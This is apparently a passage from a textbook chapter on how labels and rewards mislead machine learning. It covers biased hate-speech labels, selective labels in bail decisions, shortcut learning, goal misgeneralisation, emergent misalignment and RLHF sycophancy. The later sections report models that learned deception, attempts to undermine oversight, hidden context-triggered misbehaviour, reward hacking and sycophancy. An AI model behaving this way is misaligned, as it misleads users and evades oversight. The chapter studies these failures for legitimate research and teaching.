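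To look for the source of such errors, they examined two widely used collections of tweets, with about 25,000 and 100,000 labelled examples. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that labellers had not marked offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of the AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in English more typical of White users. On a separate set of tweets from people who had reported their race, it gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for White users.

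These figures alone don't prove that the labellers were biased. The first collection came from a search using a list of hate speech terms, which could have brought in different kinds of tweet in each dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than another, and acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

Their experiment on instructions is better evidence because it kept the tweets the same. They collected five labels per tweet for 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for the AAE tweets.

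| Information given to workers | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When the average ratings also counted "maybe" answers, the differences from the first group were statistically significant, except for the effect of dialect on "offends me". Better instructions can therefore change the labels, but the experiment had no independent correct answers, so we can't tell how many of the changes were corrections. The workers, about 75% of whom were White, may also have answered differently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

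Another possible remedy is to change who does the labelling. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51).

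The pattern was much weaker for AAE. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating AAE posts as racist and no significant correlation with rating them as offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. More conservative people rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Black and White participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of AAE in either study. Only about 80 people in the first study were Black, too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result gives little reason to expect that recruiting by race alone would remove the bias against the dialect.

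A company could instead select labellers by their beliefs, but it would then be deciding whose view of offence to enforce. It could also write a stricter definition of harm, but the labellers of both tweet collections in the 2019 study had detailed definitions, and their labels still had the pattern described above. A definition may make labellers more consistent without making them familiar with a dialect, so the company also needs people who understand AAE to check a sample of the labels.

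Some evidence suggests that this kind of bias reaches deployed systems. In a pilot analysis, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for prejudiced posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and a correlation with one group's ratings doesn't show that the tool learned from people like them.

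### Outcomes known for only some people

Labels can also mislead when every one of them is correct, because earlier decisions can determine which cases have labels. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives its name to this situation.

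Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Half come to court with a relative who promises to bring them back. If released, 10% of this half would miss their trial, compared with 50% of the other half. The judge notices the relatives, releases the first 500 and jails the rest. The court's database has no field for relatives, so a model trained on the 500 recorded outcomes predicts a 10% risk for anyone with this age, charge and record. If the court relied on the model and released all 1,000, about 300 would miss their trial, rather than the 100 the model predicts.

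The usual test would not reveal this error, because it too would include only people the judge had released, and adding more cases from the same judge would not help. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) consider bail a good test of machine learning because judges make millions of bail decisions a year based on predictions about defendants. They also point out that missing outcomes complicate any comparison between an algorithm and the judges.

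A standard correction for unrepresentative data gives more weight to under-represented kinds of cases. This can't work in the example because the database doesn't distinguish the two halves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the experts knew. For instance, if judges jail everyone with a certain record, there are no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight. The paper proposes adding information from cases that experts decide consistently. This is reasonable if their consistency reflects knowledge, but if they share a prejudice, the resulting labels would reflect it.

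Variation between decision-makers offers another way to test a model. The method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, called contraction, requires a court that assigns cases to judges at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss their trial. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 110 miss theirs. The test then has three steps:

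1. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
2. The researcher removes the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the model had jailed them, which leaves 700.
3. The researcher counts how many of those 700 missed their trial.

If the answer is 80, the model appears to do better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The rates have to match because a court could prevent every missed trial by jailing everyone. The researcher knows all the outcomes needed because the lenient judge released all 900.

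The result does not measure how well the model would perform on its own, because the lenient judge had already jailed 100 people whom the model might have released. The test also cannot evaluate release rates higher than the most lenient judge's, and it fails if judges receive different kinds of cases, for example if one judge handles all the violent crimes.

Researchers are still improving these methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on how to evaluate AI systems using data from the decisions those systems are meant to improve. The work includes a test of the methods in a criminal justice setting. A lender can check its refusals more directly by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. A court could hardly do the same with defendants it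 considers dangerous, because they might harm someone if released.

The company with the message filter could have this problem after launch. If it retrains the filter on recipients' complaints, it will have no complaints about blocked messages and no evidence that any of them were harmless.

### Fairness audits that use biased labels

A fairness audit compares a model's errors across groups, usually by checking its predictions against recorded labels. If the labels are biased against one group, a discriminatory model can pass the audit and a fair one can fail.

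Suppose a test set contains 1,100 messages in AAE and 1,100 in standard English, with 100 harmful messages in each dialect. Labellers mark 300 harmless AAE messages as harmful and get everything else right. The company tests a filter that copies the labellers and another that makes no mistakes.

| | Filter that copies the labellers | Filter without mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" AAE messages missed, according to the audit | 0% | 75% |
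| "Harmful" standard English messages missed, according to the audit | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless AAE messages actually blocked | 30% | 0% |
| Harmless standard English messages actually blocked | 0% | 0% |

The audit finds no difference between groups for the filter that blocks 30% of harmless AAE messages. The perfect filter, however, appears to miss 300 of the 400 AAE messages labelled harmful. The company could equalise the miss rates only by blocking harmless AAE messages or letting through harmful ones in standard English.

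An audit that measures only accuracy can also miss bias against one group. The first classifier in the 2019 tweet study had a false alarm rate of 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on tweets in White-aligned English, even though it agreed with the labels more often on AAE tweets (94.3% against 87.5%). Even the false alarm rates leave out any harmless tweets that the labellers had wrongly marked offensive.

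*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) states that label bias is "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could come from the labels or from the people themselves. It adds that researchers can sometimes assess the bias by comparing the label with another measure of the same outcome, if they make certain assumptions. Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison using chronic conditions and laboratory tests. Chew and colleagues cite earlier work that tries to recover the underlying target with a statistical model before judging fairness, though such a model needs its own assumptions about how the errors arise.

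*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of statistics. It says a conventional validity check would have approved the hospital algorithm, since cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. That is true if the check only tests whether the algorithm predicts cost. Ordinary statistics would have revealed the problem if the check had tested whether cost reflects need equally well in each racial group. But to run that test, someone has to suspect the label and have another measure of need to compare it with.

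Missing outcomes make an audit harder still. To compare how often an algorithm would wrongly recommend jail for Black and White defendants, an auditor must know how many people in each group would have returned to court, including those judges jailed. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) presents tools for this problem that use naturally occurring variation resembling an experiment.

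One way an auditor can use variation between judges is to extend a trend. Suppose that, among defendants of one race, 12% of those released miss their trial under judges who release 60%, 15% under judges who release 75%, and 18% under judges who release 90%. If the trend continued, 20% would miss their trial under a judge who released everyone. The auditor could repeat this for each race and estimate the error rates from the results. However, the step from 90% to 100% concerns people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so there are no recorded outcomes to check it against.

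## Why many different rules fit the same labels

Even correct labels determine a model's behaviour only on the labelled examples. Several rules can fit all of those labels but give different outputs on other examples.

### Two rules with the same loss

Suppose every harmful message in the company's training set happens to contain an insult, and no harmless message does. The filter could learn to detect either harm or insults.

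| Message | Label | Rule that detects harm | Rule that detects insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "Pay up, idiot, or I'll break your legs" | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Training: "Send me your PIN, you moron" | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Training: "Dinner at eight?" | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| New: "Please confirm your PIN to keep your account open" | none yet | harmful | harmless |
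| New: "Happy birthday, you idiot" | none yet | harmless | harmful |

If each rule gives its answer a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of 0.01 on every training message. On the two new messages, the insult rule gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, so its loss on each would be 4.61. A test set from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem, because insults and harm coincide there too.

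Far more than two rules usually fit the same labels. Suppose the filter checks each message only for an insult, a link and a request for money. Each can be present or absent, so there are eight kinds of message. If the training set contains only four of them, a rule can label each of the other four either way and still fit the training labels perfectly, so 2⁴ = 16 rules do.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The procedure's inductive biases and chance then determine which model it returns.

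In the filter with one weight per word, frequent clues tend to get larger weights. Suppose 100 harmful messages all contain "idiot", and each also contains one of 20 threatening words, which appear five times each. In one pass through these messages, the training program raises the weight of "idiot" 100 times and the weight of each threatening word only five times. A new threat without "idiot" then gets a much lower score than one with it. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a clue that works in the training data but fails in situations that matter.

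### Traces left by the people who write examples

When people write the examples as well as the labels, a model can use their writing habits as shortcuts. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) studied SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. Its makers had shown workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model is meant to compare the two sentences in each pair, but the researchers trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

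The classifier could do this because workers wrote each kind of sentence in similar ways. They often wrote false sentences by using words such as "nobody" and "no", or by saying that somebody was sleeping. They wrote true ones by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". These habits did not make any label wrong, and some may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence about two dogs in a field.

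Gururangan and colleagues also tested three models that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on pairs that the one-sentence classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They conclude that such models rely heavily on these clues, which they call annotation artefacts. Some drop was inevitable because the second group leaves out the easiest pairs. A score of 72.7% is still far better than guessing, so the models were probably comparing the sentences in many cases.

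Other datasets besides SNLI have this problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that saw only one sentence of each pair did better than always guessing the most common label in six of ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in sentences written by language models, so replacing the human writers with language models doesn't remove the problem.

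A model can also learn to recognise individual writers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested this on three collections. One of these was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of the examples. The researchers trained a model on examples from some writers and tested it on examples from five others. They did this with five different groups of test writers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than when they split the examples at random. Each test group had only about 40 to 130 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

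The unseen writers might have written harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved some of a prolific writer's examples from the test set to the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a second collection, so difficulty was not the main cause. Accuracy barely changed in MultiNLI, a much larger collection with 380 writers. The same problem could arise in supervised fine-tuning, where a small group of contractors may write many of the responses.

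### Shortcuts in medical images

In medicine, a shortcut can make a model fail on the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can identify many collapsed lungs in X-rays by finding the drain, but undiagnosed patients don't have one yet. On two public X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers excluded images with drains.

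D'Amour and colleagues mention a similar case in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. They distinguish this from underspecification. The ink may reflect something the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored it would do worse on the usual test. In an underspecified problem, a model that used the right features would do just as well on that test, but training might still produce one that uses the wrong features.

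### Equally accurate models that differ in use

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on altered pictures. How much the scores varied depended on the alteration, and for brightened pictures the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Copies of a larger model with more pretraining were more accurate on every test, but their scores still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

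The same thing happened with models intended for clinics. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions also seemed to differ in how well they worked on one skin type, although the researchers call that result exploratory. A hospital with only the standard test scores would have no good reason to choose one copy over another.

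### Agents that keep their skill and pursue the wrong goal

Rewards can be as ambiguous as labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, called an agent, trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent got a reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

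They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, the agent still acts competently but gets a low reward, because it behaves as if it had a different goal. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed policy with no goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the first probability is higher.

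The same observed behaviour can fit several goals. In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, which didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

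An agent that keeps its skill in a new setting can do more damage than one that loses it and usually fails, because it can competently bring about something nobody wanted. These experiments used small agents in simple games, so they show that this failure is possible, but not how common it is in larger systems.

### Emergent misalignment

In language models, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer can cause misbehaviour in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with code containing security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the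 training data.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers found misaligned answers at a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour spread.

The original study included two controls. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either, at least in the tests used at the time, so the flaws alone don't explain the result. Insecure code that nobody requested fits the rule "write flawed Python", but it also fits the rule "act against the user", which applies to every conversation.

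*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when somebody needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning was used to reward wrong answers. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks produced no broad misalignment on the paper's main test, but it did increase deception and attempts to undermine oversight.

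They then mixed good and bad answers to see how much bad data causes misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. These percentages are far above the error rate of most carefully labelled datasets, and the answers were bad on purpose, so the experiments don't show that ordinary labellers' mistakes have this effect.

### What changes inside the model

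Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They worked in three steps:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and picked 1,000 whose activity had risen.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether that reduced it.
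3. They read the texts that activated the ten most effective features.

Wang and colleagues named the most influential feature "toxic persona" because it responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm. The researchers suggest that a model learns many such characters in pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give those answers, because this lowers the loss, and the model then also shows more of those characters' other behaviour.

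In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that removing such stories from pretraining would prevent the effect.

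Even if many rules fit the bad answers, training seems to favour the broad rule over the narrow one in the settings studied here. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules but found no strong example of a run that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also cites a comparison in which no training method fully kept the narrow behaviour while preventing it from spreading.

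### Partial and failed replications

Other models are often much less affected. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with two random seeds each. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Two models met this standard with both seeds, and three met it with only one. The two that met it with both seeds were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters.

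In five of the seven affected runs, stopping the training early gave a model that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not yet misaligned. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining, but their medical experiment supports this less well. All 12 models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, and early stopping never prevented this without losing more than 10% of the task. This may be partly because the test asked about safety and harm, which the medical data also concerned.

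*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found large differences among eight open models, with the two newest least affected. Two of the eight had lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so their worse scores may partly reflect that loss rather than a change in how they behave towards people.

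Recovery from misalignment is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment by fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in response length. When lengths were matched, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. Together, these studies leave little doubt that the effect exists, but the rate of misalignment in one model is a poor guide to the rate in another.

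### Inoculation prompting and hidden triggers

The educational control suggests that giving the model a reason for the bad answers during training can reduce emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from examples of cheating. It also reduced misalignment from training on odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

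The cross-entropy loss likely explains this. Suppose a model normally gives a flawed line of code a probability of 0.02. The loss is 3.91, and the push towards that line, which is 1 minus the probability, is 0.98. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51 and the push to 0.40. The model can then fit the data with less change to its general behaviour. Consistent with this, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention them had no such effect.

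Inoculation can also leave misbehavior that certain prompts trigger. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if it meant the opposite. Models from the educational control also misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from their training. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the training responses came from the model itself or included reasoning.

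Adding good data had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked it to answer the same questions as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%. Training on ten thousand good examples after the bad ones did not remove the effect either. Wang and colleagues measured how much bad data it takes for misbehaviour to appear on ordinary questions, so the amounts they found are not safe limits.

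A rule that applies only in certain contexts explains these results. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes contained both fish and poison, and the rest contained neither. The rule "be harmful when the subject is the sea" fits them all. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

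Early stopping may have the same limitation. Under prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer method that prepares the model before fine-tuning. It reduced misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, about as much as inoculation prompting did. These methods reduce the risk, but developers who use them still have to test the model on prompts that resemble the bad data.

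### Varied data, counterexamples and shifted tests

A few examples can be enough to separate two rules if the rules disagree on them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze where the reward's position varied within an area around one corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until that area was quite large.

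For the message filter, the company could add examples of polite fraud and friendly insults to the training set. If these made up 2% of the set, the insult rule's average loss would rise from 0.01 to about 0.10, while the harm rule's would stay at 0.01. But each added example eliminates only the rules that mislabel it. In the example with eight kinds of message, labels for a fifth kind reduce the number of possible rules from 16 to 8. With 30 yes-or-no features instead of three, there are more than a billion kinds of message, so the company has to decide which ones matter.

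Deleting the examples that contain a shortcut is less reliable. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every false sentence containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two categories and become a new clue. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

The company also needs tests that differ from its training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds. A stratified test measures performance separately for different groups, such as messages with and without insults. A shifted test uses data from elsewhere, such as another messaging service. Geva and colleagues recommend a version in which different people write the training and test examples. A contrastive test changes one detail and checks the output. If the filter blocks "I'll break your legs, idiot" but lets through "I'll break your legs", it is relying on the insult.

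All of these tests require somebody to suspect the right clue. Testers who had never thought of fishing would have passed the model trained on poisoned recipes. Testers can find unexpected weaknesses by training several copies of a model with different seeds and looking for inputs on which the copies disagree. This needs no labels. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models disagreed on 51% of pictures of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same categories. The method can't reveal a shortcut that every copy has learned, because the copies will agree on the wrong answer.

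## Learning from people's preferences between answers

A question such as "How should I reply to my landlord?" has many good answers, and no program can check them. Developers therefore often show labellers two answers and ask which is better. A language model trained on these preference labels can learn qualities that are hard to write down, but the labels also reflect what labellers find pleasing or convincing.

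### The case for comparing answers

Suppose the company with the message filter adds a chat assistant that gives users advice about messages. Supervised fine-tuning would require labellers to write whole answers, which takes time and skill. To give a preference label, they read two answers and click on the one they prefer. Someone who couldn't write a clear explanation of bank fraud can often tell which of two explanations is clearer, so the assistant can learn to write better than its labellers do.

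Comparing answers also removes some differences in how strictly labellers score. If one labeller would score two answers 8 and 6 and another would score them 5 and 3, they still agree about which answer is better. Unlike demonstrations, the labels cover the model's own mistakes, because the model writes the answers.

Learning from comparisons has two drawbacks. Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and judging answers is easier than writing them only if the labeller can see what is wrong with an answer.

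Even critics of preference labels accept that these labels have improved language models. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work, including InstructGPT, in which RLHF raised people's ratings of answer quality. Such ratings are good evidence about clarity, tone and following instructions, which readers can judge directly, but weaker evidence about correctness, because the same kind of judgement was used both to train the model and to measure the improvement.

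### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts two rewards into the probability that a labeller will choose answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The filter used this same function to turn its score into a probability. Here the score is the difference between the two rewards. The loss is again cross-entropy. If the labeller chose A, it is −ln P(A over B), and each update raises A's reward and lowers B's.

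Suppose a user says they prefer texting and asks whether to answer a difficult message by phone or text. Two answers are equally good, but only one agrees with the user. If 60% of labellers choose the agreeing answer, the loss is lowest when the formula gives a 0.6 probability of choosing it, which requires a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 0.41 and 0 fit the labels as well as 3.41 and 3.

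The formula assumes that one number per answer can explain all the choices. If labellers choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the formula requires that they choose A over C 69% of the time. The formula also can't distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the labellers strongly want short answers and half strongly want long ones, the reward gap between a short and a long answer is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared about length.

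### How training amplifies a mild preference

The developer next trains the language model to write answers with high rewards. Without a limit, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The penalty weight λ sets how much each unit of divergence costs. For a fixed reward model, the best possible result has a simple form. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

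starting probability × e^(r/λ)

With a reward gap of 0.41 and a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^4.05, or about 58. A model that began at even odds then gives the agreeing answer about 98% of the time.

| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Agreeing answers, starting from 50% | Agreeing answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
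| 0.5 | 2.3 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 37% |

The reward model correctly predicts that 60% of labellers will choose the agreeing answer. The amplification comes from the objective, which favours the higher-scoring answer even when its lead is small. By contrast, if 60% of demonstrations agreed, supervised fine-tuning would train the model to agree 60% of the time.

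### Over-optimisation

Reward models also make mistakes, and training makes the answers they overrate more common. The effect is easy to see in best-of-N sampling, where a program draws N answers from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger N selects more strongly for high reward, much as a smaller penalty weight does in training.

Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers at exactly their true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1% are worthless answers that cite an invented source, and the reward model gives each a score of 2.

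| Answers drawn | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing among ten answers helps a lot, but choosing among a thousand nearly always returns an answer with an invented source. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the answers were steadily improving. Testing the reward model on a random sample of answers would also suggest that it works well, because it judges 99% of them correctly.

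Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of people so that they could measure quality cheaply. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) summarise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the trained reward model's scores kept rising after the gold model's scores had begun to fall. They also cite later work that found related problems in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on comparisons. The gold model was a stand-in for human judgement, so these experiments are better evidence for the pattern than for where the turning point lies with real labellers.

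### When RLHF increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief conflicts with the facts or with good judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when training against a reward model increases it. Take a user who asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. Each possible reply either endorses this false belief or corrects it. If the starting model endorses it with probability p, training changes that probability by

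p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over the starting model's endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Every factor except m₁ − m₀ is positive, so sycophancy on this prompt rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If every endorsing answer has a reward of 0.41, every correcting answer has 0, and λ is 0.1, then m₁ is 57.7 and m₀ is 1. Starting from p = 0.5, sycophancy rises by 0.25 × 56.7/29.3 = 0.48, to the same 98% as before.

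With a very heavy penalty, the condition depends only on whether endorsing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that if labellers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two averages equals the average log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a labeller chooses a given endorsing answer over a given correcting one.

Endorsing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only once in 1,000 comparisons. Endorsing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 6.91, or about −0.33. With a penalty weight of 10, training reduces endorsement from 50% to 49.7%. With a weight of 0.1, it raises endorsement to 98%, because training avoids the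 one bad answer and concentrates on the nine good ones. The average reward therefore does not reliably predict the effect of strong optimisation.

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues relax one of these conditions by showing that the average reward still favours endorsement if labellers' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all the choice probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward model misjudges them by 0.02 on average, the average log-odds in favour of endorsement must be above 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 to guarantee this. A consistent 60% preference for endorsement gives log-odds of 0.41, well above that threshold.

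They also point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never endorses the belief, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That conclusion is too reassuring when optimisation is strong. In the table of penalty weights, a model that starts out endorsing the belief 1% of the time ends at 37% when the weight is 0.1.

The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The right amount for a prompt is λ ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the simple example, it is 0.1 × ln 57.7 = 0.41, which exactly cancels the labellers' bias. The corrected model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. The correction does not reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had.

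To apply the correction, a developer needs a program that detects both false beliefs and endorsements of them. Endorsement can be as subtle as a choice of which facts to mention, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. That is some evidence for the general approach, but there is none yet that this version preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder penalty would.

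### Preference data that favour agreement

The 60% in these examples is invented. To find out what real labellers prefer, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then predicted the labellers' choices from these features and were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

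Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer labellers chose. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. With a penalty weight of 0.1, however, a shift from 50% to 56% would become 92% if nothing offset it. Labellers also favoured truthful answers, so being untrue counts against an answer that endorses a user's false belief.

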